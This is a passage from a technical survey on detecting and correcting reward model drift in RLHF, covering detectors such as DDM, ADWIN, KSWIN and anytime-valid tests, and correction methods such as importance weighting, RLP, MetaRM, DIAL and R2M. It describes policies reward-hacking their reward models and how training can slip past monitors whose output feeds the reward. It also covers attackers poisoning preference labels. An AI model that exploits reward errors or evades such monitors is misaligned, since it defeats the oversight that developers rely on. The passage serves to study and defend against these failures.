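| Rises by 1 point per 500 labels | 3,700 | 5,400 |

ADWIN detects the large jump slightly sooner than DDM because it compares the new labels with the old ones instead of averaging them together. For the smaller jump, it needs almost ten times as many labels as DDM. In the last row, the reward model's error rate has reached 30% when DDM raises the alarm and 33% when ADWIN does.

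Bifet and Gavaldà introduced ADWIN in 2007 and divided δ by the window length because ADWIN tests many splits. Komiyama and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which treats the window length as fixed although it depends on the data. Their own analysis uses δ = 1/T³ for a stream of T values. With T = 10,000 and 1,000 old labels, the first term of ε alone is 11.8 points, so ADWIN would never detect the jump from 22% to 30%.

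ADWIN therefore suits streams that don't need paid labels better. One candidate is the outlier indicator used in Miao and colleagues' Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. The indicator is 1 when a response lies unusually far from the starting policy's outputs and 0 otherwise, so every response in the training run supplies a value. Detecting a rise in the share of outliers from 1% to 10% would take about 1,500 responses on each side of the change, which may be only a few training steps. ADWIN also needs no prior guess about how fast the stream changes, and the average of its remaining window is a usable estimate of the current level.

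### KSWIN for representation distances

KSWIN, introduced in 2020, can detect changes that leave the average untouched. As Choudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Concept Drift in the Presence of Sparsity*, describe it, the method keeps the last n values and compares the newest r of them with the other n − r. The comparison is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the share of values in a group that are at most x. The test statistic is the largest vertical distance between the two groups' curves:

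D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

alarm if D > √(−ln α / r)

where α sets the sensitivity. Take the Mahalanobis distances of individual responses, and suppose their standard deviation doubles while their average stays the same. If they are roughly normally distributed, D is about 0.16. With r = 300 and α = 0.001 the threshold is 0.15, so KSWIN would raise an alarm, whereas a test of averages would have nothing to detect. For right-or-wrong labels the method has no such advantage. D is then simply the difference between two error rates, and detecting a jump from 22% to 30% takes r = 1,080 labels.

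Mavromatis, De Feo and Khan (2024) warn in *FLAME* that KSWIN produces many false alarms, especially when the data are periodic and the window is large. A training run that alternates between mathematics problems and casual conversation could trigger such false alarms unless every check uses the same prompts.

A moving window also hides slow drift. Suppose the average distance rises steadily by one standard deviation over 20,000 responses, and KSWIN compares the newest 300 with the 1,000 before them. The two groups' means differ by only 0.03 standard deviations, which gives a D of about 0.01. D stays about that small at every step, however far the policy has moved in total. Comparing the newest responses with a fixed sample from the starting policy would make the accumulated change visible.

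### How long the monitoring window should be

Besides an alarm, a developer usually wants an estimate of the reward model's current accuracy. The simplest is its accuracy on the labels from the last w rounds. A longer window reduces sampling error but includes labels from when the reward model was more accurate. (Which old comparisons to use for retraining is a separate question, covered later.)

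Let n be the number of labels per round, s the standard deviation of a single label and g the fall in accuracy per round. The window contains nw labels, so the sampling error is s/√(nw). The average label is about w/2 rounds old, so the estimate is too high by about gw/2. The total is

s/√(nw) + gw/2

A short window makes the first term large and a long one makes the second term large. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

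w = (s / (g√n))^(2/3)

At 78% accuracy, s = √(0.78 × 0.22) = 0.41. With 500 labels per round, the best window is about 1.5 rounds if accuracy falls by 1 point per round and about 4.4 rounds if it falls by 0.2 points.

| Fall in accuracy per round | Best window | Sampling error | Error from old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.5 rounds | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.2 points | 4.4 rounds | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |

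A slightly wrong w adds little error. When accuracy falls by 1 point per round, the total error is 2.3 points at the best window length, 2.4 with a one-round window and 2.6 with a three-round window. A ten-round window would raise it to 5.6 points, almost all of it from old labels, and would make the reward model look much better than it is. Minimizing the average squared error instead gives the same formula for w, multiplied by 1.26.

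The exponent 2/3 also appears in Komiyama and colleagues' analysis of ADWIN, which shows that if the average changes by at most b per value, the window is likely to grow to a length of order b^(−2/3). When accuracy falls by 1 point per 500 labels, the formula for w gives a window of (s/b)^(2/3), or about 750 labels, but an ADWIN window that starts when the drift does would grow to about 6,300 labels before its first cut, with δ = 0.002. ADWIN's window is longer because an alarm requires strong evidence that the difference is not due to chance, while estimating the current level only requires balancing two errors.

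The formula requires a guess for g, which a developer could base on earlier training runs. Pesaranghader and colleagues' detector stacks sliding windows of different lengths over the same stream instead of relying on one length, so short windows can detect sudden changes and long ones can detect small or gradual changes.

### How well the detectors transfer to reward models

No published study appears to have run DDM, Page–Hinkley, ADWIN or KSWIN on a reward model while a policy trained against it. The evidence comes from other models and from calculations like those above.

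Standard drift detectors can fail completely on short streams. In *AdaptLSTM*, Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) forecast the computing load of Alibaba's servers and artificially changed the data in four ways, including a sudden change and a gradual one. Each stream contained 301 forecast errors. ADWIN and DDM never raised an alarm in any of the four scenarios on either of two datasets, and Page–Hinkley raised between zero and five. A simple rule that compared the average of the last 20 errors with the average on validation data collected before deployment raised about 40 alarms in most scenarios.

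On the first dataset, ADWIN failed because the change was too small for it to detect. Errors rose by about 5%, which was 0.025 on the rescaled range from 0 to 1. With 150 values on each side and δ = 0.05, the formula above requires a difference of 0.20. On the second dataset, a sudden change roughly quadrupled the average error, which should trigger an alarm according to the same formula, so the result there may reflect the implementation more than the method. The simple rule is also unsuitable for monitoring a reward model, because it counts any excess over the validation average as drift and does nothing to limit false alarms. But 301 values is a realistic length for a stream with one value per training step or per labelling round, and the test shows that the absence of an alarm on such a stream is weak evidence that no drift occurred.

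#### Slow changes

ADWIN also had trouble with gradual drift in larger simulations. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulated streams of 10,000 examples in which the rule connecting inputs to labels changed halfway through. In 27 configurations with gradual drift, ADWIN never triggered a retraining. The classifier in those runs updated itself after every example, which kept its error rate steady. When the classifier stayed frozen between retrainings, as a reward model usually does, ADWIN still used only 30% of the retrainings available under gradual drift. Dasari limited ADWIN's window to 500 examples. By the formula above, the two halves of such a window must differ by 22 points for ADWIN to detect drift, and a change spread over 1,000 examples will rarely produce so large a difference within 500.

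Dasari also tried a fixed threshold, which triggered a retraining whenever the error rate over the last 200 examples exceeded 27%. The normal rate was 23.8%, and the standard error of a 200-example average is 3 points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal. For a frozen classifier with fast retraining, this rule used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change, which exhausted its budget and left none for afterward. A developer who sets a dashboard alarm at a round number can easily place it too close to the normal rate in the same way.

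Gradual onset also makes a detector hard to evaluate. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a language model judge and added a bonus for a known flaw, such as praising its own answer, so they could measure the gap between the biased and unbiased scores at every step. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which both this gap and the share of high-scoring outputs with the flaw were large enough, and tried 12 pairs of thresholds. In one run, most thresholds placed the onset at or near step 301, but the latest placed it at step 443. An alarm at step 400 could be 99 steps late or 43 steps early, depending on the thresholds.

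Wang and colleagues tested language model agents that read the training logs, but they did not test streaming detectors. The best agent's estimates differed from the reference steps by a total of 120 steps over six runs, with 82 of those in the run with the uncertain onset. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step in isolation, found no hacking in three of the six runs. The measured gap is a suitable stream for Page–Hinkley, so these runs would be a good first test of that detector.

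#### Changes that the policy causes

A policy may learn to exploit the reward model on only a small share of responses. In the previous section's example, the reward model's accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on the 5% of pairs with an unusually high score, which raised its overall error rate only from 20% to 22%. After 1,000 labels at 20% error, DDM's alarm threshold is 23.8%, so DDM would never detect the change. A separate DDM for the high-scoring pairs, with 250 earlier labels at 20% error, would raise an alarm after about 36 new ones.

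Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same effect in a simulated language model product whose quality fell on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall, whether it sent 10%, 20% or 30% of the outputs to an expensive judge. Using a separate monitor for each topic made the fall detectable at those same percentages. More monitors mean more chances of a false alarm, so Li divided the allowed false alarm rate among them.

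Combining several detectors is another common suggestion. Choudhary and colleagues found that no single detector was best by every measure, and used a majority vote. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) requires three tests to agree, because false alarms are a bigger problem in that system than a short delay. But if three independent tests each detect a change 80% of the time, all three detect it only 51% of the time. Requiring agreement is even worse for a reward model, because different monitoring streams reveal different failures. A falsely confident answer may show up in fresh labels but look normal in the reward model's representation.

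### Repeated testing and anytime-valid tests

Running a drift test repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent rounds is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Training runs are prone to this problem because developers check their monitors continually and may stop as soon as something looks wrong.

Li measured the effect on language model judges, the closest published case to a reward model. A judge's provider can change the underlying model without notice. To detect this, Li had the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of items that people had already labelled. Neither the items nor the human labels change, so a shift in the gap between judge and labels must come from the judge. Li applied three tests:

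- A standard significance test on a rolling window, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams without any change.
- A Page–Hinkley test with a carefully calibrated threshold kept false alarms within its limit, but detected a real change to a more lenient judge only 8% of the time.
- An anytime-valid test detected a real change of model version in all 60 runs.

Anytime-valid tests keep their false alarm rate however often a developer looks at the results. Many of them work like a series of bets. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a reward model's error rate has risen above 22%. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new label that the reward model is wrong:

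wealth after t labels = product of [1 + λᵢ(xᵢ − 0.22)] for i = 1, …, t

where xᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The developer has to choose the size of each bet, λᵢ, before seeing the label, and must keep it small enough that wealth can't become negative. If the error rate is really 22% or less, the bets make no profit on average. Ville's inequality then says that the probability of wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of being false over the whole training run. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same guarantee to evaluate language models while labels are still coming in.

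With λ = 0.47, each error multiplies wealth by 1.36 and each correct ranking multiplies it by 0.90. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a 30% error rate divided by its probability at a 22% error rate (0.30/0.22 and 0.70/0.78). If the true error rate is 30%, wealth grows by about 1.7% per label and reaches 20 after roughly 170 labels.

That figure assumes the test starts when the error rate jumps. If the test had already made the same bets on 1,000 labels at 22% error, it would have lost almost everything and would need about another 1,000 labels to recover. One solution is to start a new test in every round and give each a share of the allowed false alarm rate, α. The shares add up to α if the test that starts in round j has an alarm threshold of j(j + 1)/α. With 500 labels per round, the jump comes at the start of the third round, where the threshold is 3 × 4/0.05 = 240. The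 new test reaches it after about 320 labels, or about 410 if the developer had expected a rise to only 26% and chosen smaller bets. DDM needed 550 labels and doesn't guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate.

The smaller bets also work well for slow drift. If the error rate rises by 1 percentage point per round, the first alarm comes after about 2,400 labels, when the error rate is 27%. In the same situation, DDM needs 3,700 labels and ADWIN needs 5,400.

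These figures are optimistic because they treat the starting error rate of 22% as known. An estimate from 1,000 labels has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the true rate had been 24% from the start, the test would eventually raise an alarm without any drift. A developer can allow for this by testing for a rise above, say, 25%, but detecting drift then takes longer. In the product monitor, Li allowed a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) discusses a related method that compares how likely a series of scores is under failure and under success. Estimating those probabilities from limited data weakens the guarantee, so the method sets its threshold using further held-out examples.

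The labels don't have to be independent, which helps in policy training because labels from one round may influence how the developer trains the policy, and so the responses in the next. The guarantee still holds as long as the probability of an error, given everything that came before, is at most 22% when there is no drift. The sampling must not favor difficult pairs unless each group of pairs has its own test and starting rate.

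Like any fixed test set, Li's labelled items can't reveal drift in a frozen reward model. But if a language model judge supplies the fresh labels, such a set can show whether the judge has changed. Without this check, a developer could mistake the effect of a new version of the judge for a decline in the reward model.

### Adversarial drift

Standard drift detectors are designed for data that nobody is manipulating. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) considers an attacker who adds false data to a stream. The attacker may fake a change so that the system adapts to false data, or may slow the system's adaptation to a real change. Existing detectors cannot distinguish the attacker's changes from genuine ones. Korycki and Krawczyk propose a detector that trains a small neural network to reconstruct normal data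 and signals drift when the reconstruction error rises. The training method limits the influence of corrupted examples.

If strangers can submit preference labels, for example through feedback buttons in a public product, they could coordinate false labels to make an accurate reward model appear to be failing. Many streaming systems also begin storing recent examples after a warning and train the replacement model on them, so an attacker who triggers the alarm would also supply the new training data. Having trusted annotators rejudge a random sample of the suspicious labels before retraining would expose a crude attack.

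Policy training can also defeat a monitor whose output is part of the reward, even though the policy has no intent to deceive, because training favors whatever raises the reward. For example, if the reward penalizes distance from the starting policy's outputs, a detector that measures the same distance could fail to trigger while the policy exploits reward model errors on responses similar to those outputs. Fresh labels that are not used in the reward do not have this weakness, and the policy cannot directly change them if the annotators are independent, so at least one detector should run on them.

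## Correcting the reward model without new labels

Fresh labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to correct a drifting reward model using only the original comparisons and the policy's unlabelled outputs. This is possible in principle under covariate shift, because the unlabelled outputs show which responses the reward model now has to score and the old labels still show how people judge. But the outputs contain no information about what people would think of them, so anything a method learns about preferences has to come from the old labels, another model or an assumption. If people's standards have changed, the old labels are out of date and none of these methods can help.

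### Importance weighting

Importance weighting reuses the original comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. If ℓ is the reward model's loss on a pair of responses a and b, its average over pairs from the current policy πᵢ equals a weighted average over pairs from the starting policy π₁:

average of ℓ under πᵢ = average of w · ℓ under π₁

w = [πᵢ(a | x) / π₁(a | x)] · [πᵢ(b | x) / π₁(b | x)]

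If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write a and half as likely to write b, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The probability of the prompt and the probability that an annotator prefers a to b are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the full ratio. With unlimited comparisons, minimizing the weighted loss gives θ*, the best parameters for scoring the current policy's outputs.

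Ackermann and colleagues also derive a bound for a limited number of comparisons, N. Let θ̃ be the parameters fitted to the weighted data. If the loss on a pair never exceeds C and no weight exceeds W, then with probability at least 1 − δ

L(θ̃; πᵢ) − L(θ*; πᵢ) ≤ W · [4R + C√(2 ln(2/δ) / N)]

where R measures how easily this type of reward model can fit random noise in N examples. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the other term does, so doubling the largest weight takes four times as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

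For language models, the largest weight can be very large because each ratio is a product over tokens. If the current policy is 5% more likely than the starting policy to choose each token in two 100-token responses, the pair has a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few such pairs can dominate the fit. If the logarithm of each response's ratio is normally distributed, N weighted comparisons at a KL divergence of K nats are equivalent to only about N · e^(−4K) unweighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues used 278,496 comparisons, which would be equivalent to about 5,100 at one nat, 93 at two nats and fewer than two at three nats. Their plots of training runs extend to tens of nats.

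The earlier length example has the same limit. If the starting policy's responses average 100 words with a standard deviation of 50, only about one in 30,000 exceeds 300 words. Weighting could recover the correct downward slope for a policy that averages 300 words, but only from those few long responses. If the dataset contains none, no choice of weights can correct the model to reflect that people dislike them.

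### Retraining in stages

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so Ackermann and colleagues train in stages. The first stage is ordinary RLHF. Each later stage has four steps:

1. Compute the weight of every original comparison under the current policy, and retrain the reward model on the weighted data.
2. Reset the optimizer and PPO's value function, which predicts the score a response will receive. Its old predictions no longer fit the new reward model.
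3. Replace the starting policy with the current one as the reference for the KL penalty.
4. Train the policy on another 100,000 samples.

The KL reference moves because a correctly retrained reward model is most accurate near the current policy, no longer near the starting one.

Because the raw weights vary so much, Ackermann and colleagues compress them before using them:

compressed weight = [w / (α + (1 − α)w)]^η

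The main language experiments use α = 0.9 and η = 0.001. Compression makes the fit more stable but reintroduces part of the bias that weighting is meant to remove.

They tested the method in the gold reward model set-up, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to the dataset's reference response.

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
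|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summarization | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summarization | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summarization | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summarization | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the other rows are single runs. In summarization with the 1B model, the three-stage and PPO policies each trained on 300,000 samples, so longer training does not explain the three-stage policy's better result. In a separate run, a fourth stage raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fifth raised it to 74.9%. Three stages took 653 minutes instead of 549, about 19% more. The chat policy's answers became slightly less varied, going from 11.9 to 11.3 distinct meanings among 20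 responses.

To check that the gains did not depend on the gold model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial language model, as the judge. The win rate was 57.0% with PPO, 62.9% with two stages and 70.4% with three. However, GPT-4.1 Nano also labelled the training data, so a policy that learned its biases could score higher without writing better summaries.

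### What causes the gain

The weights themselves probably contribute little. With an exponent of 0.001, a likelihood ratio of e⁵⁰ becomes about 1.05. Setting α to 0.9 caps the expression in brackets at 10, which lowers the maximum weight to 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that the current policy is e⁵⁰ times less likely to produce still gets a weight of 0.95. The retrained reward model therefore minimizes almost the same loss as the original one. Ackermann and colleagues suggest the geometric mean of the per-token ratios as a guideline, but for 106-token responses this would require an exponent of about 0.01, ten times the one they used.

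They also tried larger exponents with α set to 1, using two stages and a slightly different 1B model. PPO reached 64.4%, while the staged method reached 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03. An exponent of 0.03 turns a ratio of e⁵⁰ into 4.5, yet the result is no better than at 0.001, where the weights are nearly equal. The results don't rise or fall steadily with the exponent, which looks like random variation between single runs. Since every setting beat PPO by more than 5 points, the improvement more likely comes from something they all share.

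An ablation, which adds parts of a method one at a time, suggests what that is. The results come from one run of each variant:

| Variant | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets of the value function and optimizer | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points over PPO, compared with 9.0 for the two-stage method. The 1.1-point difference is well within the variation between runs. Ackermann and colleagues do not specify how many times this variant moved its reference. If it did so as often as the three-stage method, retraining the reward model would add 4.2 points.

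Even that gain may not come from the weights, because no experiment retrained the reward model with equal weights. Retraining on the same comparisons in a different random order usually gives a model with somewhat different individual errors. A policy that had learned to exploit the first model's errors would then lose some of its advantage, much as it would if the developer used the members of an ensemble one after another. Retraining with equal weights would test this explanation and take little compute.

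A moving reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, since the penalty no longer pulls it back there. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty has a similar effect, but PPO performed worse than the staged method at every penalty strength that Ackermann and colleagues tried. They note that ProRL, a concurrent method, makes the same change under the name "reference resets". Moving the reference helped in these experiments because true reward could still rise, but it also removes a safeguard, and would probably speed up the decline in a run where true reward has already peaked.

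The test of retraining frequency doesn't support the weights either. Retraining every 100,000 samples gave better final results than retraining every 50,000 or 25,000, and retraining every 10,000 did much worse. In theory, more frequent retraining should help, because each set of weights is correct for only one version of the policy. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value function causes the problem, since it is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reset. Each retraining also moves the KL reference, so the test changes several things at once. Repeating it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has no value function, would show whether the value function resets caused the worse results.

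The best evidence for weighting itself comes from the toy task with two-dimensional actions, where Ackermann and colleagues used the raw weights. The retrained reward model became more accurate near the current policy, and three stages produced a nearly optimal policy. They report win rates for the language models but not the retrained reward model's accuracy on current outputs, which would have tested the correction directly. The method also requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it. Developers often can't compute this for public preference datasets, which may mix responses from many models.

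### Training on the policy's unlabelled outputs

Importance weighting uses the current policy only to reweight old comparisons. Four other methods train the reward model on the policy's own outputs. RLP, from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024), either labels some of these outputs automatically or uses them to reshape the reward model's internal representation. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains the reward model to give these outputs more varied scores. DIAL, from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), trains the reward model to represent these outputs and the responses in the old comparisons similarly. R2M, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations.

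| Method | Policy and training data | Baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLP | LLaMA 7B, 10,000 comparisons, 20,000 unlabelled prompts | PPO | Win rate against a fixed model rose from 46.8% to 50.2% |
| MetaRM | Llama 2 7B, 161,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons | PPO | On helpfulness, won 65% of direct comparisons and lost 5% |
| DIAL | Gemma 2B, 227 prompts | PPO | True reward rose faster |
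| R2M | Llama 3 8B, 51,200 sampled responses | RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO | Length-controlled win rate rose from 28.4% to 34.5% |

### Pseudo-labels and self-confirmation

A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns and that training then treats as a person's judgement. The reward model itself is the easiest source. Suppose it scores a above b by a margin m, and the developer adds this pair to the training data with a as the preferred response. The derivative of the loss with respect to m is

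−(1 − σ(m))

This derivative is always negative, so training on the pair increases the margin. A reward model that was 73% confident becomes more confident, whether it was right or wrong. If the developer instead draws the label at random with the model's own probability σ(m), the average derivative is σ(m) − σ(m) = 0, so the pair provides no training signal on average.

Pseudo-labels can still help when the reward model's errors are mostly random. If 72% of the labels are correct and the mistakes follow no pattern, a model that learns general rules from many pairs can become more accurate than its labels. But if the reward model consistently overrates apologies, the pseudo-labels repeat that error and the retrained model learns it. Consistent errors are also the easiest for a policy to exploit.

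RLP bases its pseudo-labels on agreement among the policy's responses. After an ordinary PPO run, the policy writes ten responses to each prompt. A separate language model groups the responses that imply one another and so have roughly the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response, and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one. Lang and colleagues then retrain the reward model on both the human comparisons and the pseudo-labels, and train a new policy from the starting model.

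RLP assumes that a model's most common answer tends to be its best. This is reasonable for questions with a single right answer. When the policy was asked for synonyms of "tenacious", its answers agreed 70% of the time, so RLP created a label. When it was asked to describe the life and reign of King Charles II, its answers agreed only 10% of the time, and RLP skipped the prompt. Open-ended prompts, where people's tastes matter most, therefore get few pseudo-labels. The assumption is also weakest when correction is most needed. If a policy has learned to make the same confident false claim in eight of ten responses, the largest group of similar responses will contain that claim, and RLP will label it as preferred.

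Lang and colleagues compared the pseudo-labels with the judgements of language models that simulate annotators, and the two agreed 59% of the time. When the old reward model ranked two random responses, its labels agreed with those judgements 56% of the time, and a policy trained with them reached a win rate of 48.9%. The old reward model's own rankings were therefore enough to gain 2.1 of the 3.4 points by which RLP beat PPO. Each win rate comes from 805 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so these gaps could be partly due to chance. A separate evaluation with human annotators found a smaller gain for RLP over PPO, from 55.1% to 57.4%.

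The preferred responses in the pseudo-labelled pairs averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, which could teach the reward model to favor length. In an example about organizing clothes drawers, the PPO policy wrote one sentence and the RLP policy wrote a list of ten points. The list may well be more comprehensive, as Lang and colleagues describe it, but longer answers and lists are also common results of reward hacking.

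The other version of RLP creates no labels. It treats two responses to the same prompt as two views of the same thing, and trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what they share and discard what differs. This version reached a win rate of 49.1%. The idea is an awkward fit for a reward model, which has to detect the difference in quality between two responses to a prompt. Only the loss on the original human comparisons prevents the training from discarding that difference too.

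Ackermann and colleagues implemented the pseudo-label version of RLP themselves, and it did worse than PPO in three of four settings. With the 1B summarization policy, it averaged 57.1% against PPO's 62.9%, and the standard deviation between runs was 9.7 points. They did some tuning to improve its results, but because they were testing a competing method, they may not have reached its best performance. Still, RLP's gains clearly don't appear in every setting.

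### MetaRM and the spread of scores

Dou and colleagues observed that as a policy trains, the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt move closer together. They conclude that the reward model is losing its ability to tell responses apart. The policy's responses may also have become more similar in quality, in which case closer scores are correct.

MetaRM measures the spread of the scores for k responses to a prompt as

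J = (2/k²) · Σ σ(|r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ)|)

where the sum covers every pair of responses. Each training step has three parts. The algorithm first takes a trial step that increases J on the policy's current outputs, which moves the parameters from θ to θ′. It then computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on the original comparisons, using θ′. Finally, it returns to θ and applies that gradient there. The training thus looks for parameters from which the scores can spread out without harming the fit to the human labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes the aim as learning more from those original comparisons that help to separate the new outputs.

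Because the formula takes an absolute value, J does not depend on which response scores higher. A reward model that ranked every new pair backwards would have the same J as one that ranked them all correctly. All the information about preferences comes from the original comparisons, so the method works only if the features that separated good responses from bad ones in those comparisons also separate them in the new outputs.

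Larger score differences also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. The ideal policy depends on scores only through r/β, so doubling every difference has the same effect as halving the penalty. Part of MetaRM's gain may therefore come from a looser constraint on the policy, as in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments.

Dou and colleagues alternated between retraining the reward model and training the policy for four or five rounds. GPT-4 compared the policy with the starting policy on 100 prompts after each round:

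| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 64% | – |
| Helpfulness | 39% | 62% | 73% | 67% | – |
| Summarization | 51% | 55% | 67% | 78% | 72% |

The figures are the policy's wins, with ties counted separately. In the last round they fell in all three tasks, including when people judged the responses. With 100 prompts, a single fall of 5 or 6 points could be chance, but falls in all six comparisons are harder to attribute to chance. In the dialogue experiments, the reward was still rising in the fourth round. MetaRM seems to have delayed overoptimization without preventing it, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they still needed GPT-4 or human evaluation to know when to stop.

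The comparison with PPO is biased toward MetaRM. Dou and colleagues used the MetaRM policy from the best round, which they could identify only from evaluations like those in the table. That policy had three or four rounds of training, but they did not run PPO with an ordinary reward model for the same number of rounds, so some of the advantage may come from the extra rounds.

### DIAL and domain adaptation

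Domain adaptation transfers what a model has learned from labelled source data to unlabelled target data. DIAL adds a second output to the reward model, a critic that learns to distinguish source responses from target responses. The underlying language model learns to make its internal representations of the two sets so similar that the critic cannot tell them apart. At the same time, the ordinary preference loss trains the reward output on the labelled source comparisons.

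Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound. If the reward can change by at most K per unit of distance between inputs, then

error on the target ≤ error on the source + (K/2) · W₁

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance in the theorem is between the texts themselves, which training cannot change. DIAL reduces the distance between their representations, and this doesn't guarantee that good target responses will line up with good source responses.

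Wu and Choudhury describe how matching representations across tasks can fail. Suppose the source task is to find the vegetable among fruits and the target task is to find the fruit among vegetables. The model could match the two sets of representations and still learn the rule "not a fruit", which is always right on the source and always wrong on the target.

DIAL transfers well when the domains have the same structure. After training on English comparisons of legal advice, an ordinary reward model was 60% accurate on Korean translations. DIAL reached 68%, and a model trained on labelled Korean comparisons reached 69%. Transfer from short fragments of student essays to complete essays was much weaker. DIAL raised the correlation with human grades from 0.52 to 0.58, while training on graded essays gave 0.86.

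Only one experiment tested DIAL during policy training. It used XSTest, a set of questions that a model should either answer or refuse, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Another language model judged whether each response complied or refused, and its judgments served as the true reward. After every pass through the prompts, the policy wrote one new response to each, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these responses. Across three runs, true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model, and the policy did better on held-out questions. This is encouraging, but deciding whether to answer or refuse is much simpler than judging general quality, and the experiment used only 227 training prompts.

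This kind of matching also becomes a problem when the policy is successful, because half of the responses in the comparison data are rejected ones. If 90% of the current policy's responses are good, an exact match between the two distributions would force 40% of its responses to resemble rejected ones even though they are good. The preference loss counteracts this only on the comparison data. Matching also removes the difference that Miao and colleagues' Mahalanobis monitor measures, so a developer who adapts the reward model this way would need a separate model for monitoring.

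### R2M and the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* presents R2M, which passes the policy's hidden states for each response to the reward model. Hidden states are the vectors a language model computes while processing text. R2M uses them because they are related to human preferences. In the deeper layers, the hidden states of two responses are more similar on average if the responses have the same preference label. An attention module picks out relevant parts of the hidden states and combines them with the reward model's own representation, and a scoring head converts the result into a score. The influence of the hidden states grows during training. After each policy update, R2M trains only the attention module and the scoring head, which adds little computation.

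R2M's training pairs come from its own scores, with the highest-scoring response to each prompt treated as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. A second term in the loss encourages one response in each group to stand out from the others. Neither term uses outside judgement, so R2M may reinforce its own errors.

The results are nevertheless good. On the dialogue benchmark AlpacaEval 2, R2M raised the Llama policy's length-controlled win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%, and its responses became shorter. In summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the prompts, also rose from 72.3% to 77.4% or 78.6%, depending on the policy.

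This improvement may come from the hidden states. Replacing them with random noise lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 25.4%, below that of ordinary training. The dialogue policies were instruction-tuned models, whose developers had presumably already trained them on human preferences, so their hidden states could contain information that the reward model lacked. This explanation fits the summarization result less well, because that policy was apparently trained only on human-written summaries. Averaging over random errors in the pseudo-labels, as described above, may also have helped.

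Part of the gain required no preference information. When R2M used only the term that makes one response stand out, the win rate was still 31.5%, about halfway between ordinary training and the full method. Sharper score differences may simply have given the policy a stronger training signal.

Self-training can also make results worse. A variant that updated only the scoring head, without the hidden states, took its pseudo-labels from the original reward model's scores. It raised the win rate in dialogue from 28.4% to 31.0% but lowered it in summarization from 75.3% to 66.9%. Self-confirmation is an obvious possible explanation, but a reward model given extra training on labelled UltraFeedback comparisons did almost as badly in summarization, at 67.3%.

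The paper's theoretical argument does not show whether R2M corrects drift. Its bound on the reward model's error has one term for distribution shift and another for missing information about the policy, and the hidden states reduce only the second. The accuracy figures come from a fixed test set, and the policy moved further from its starting point under R2M than under ordinary training. A few hundred human comparisons of the final policy's responses would show whether the reward model was still accurate on them.

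## Retraining on new preferences

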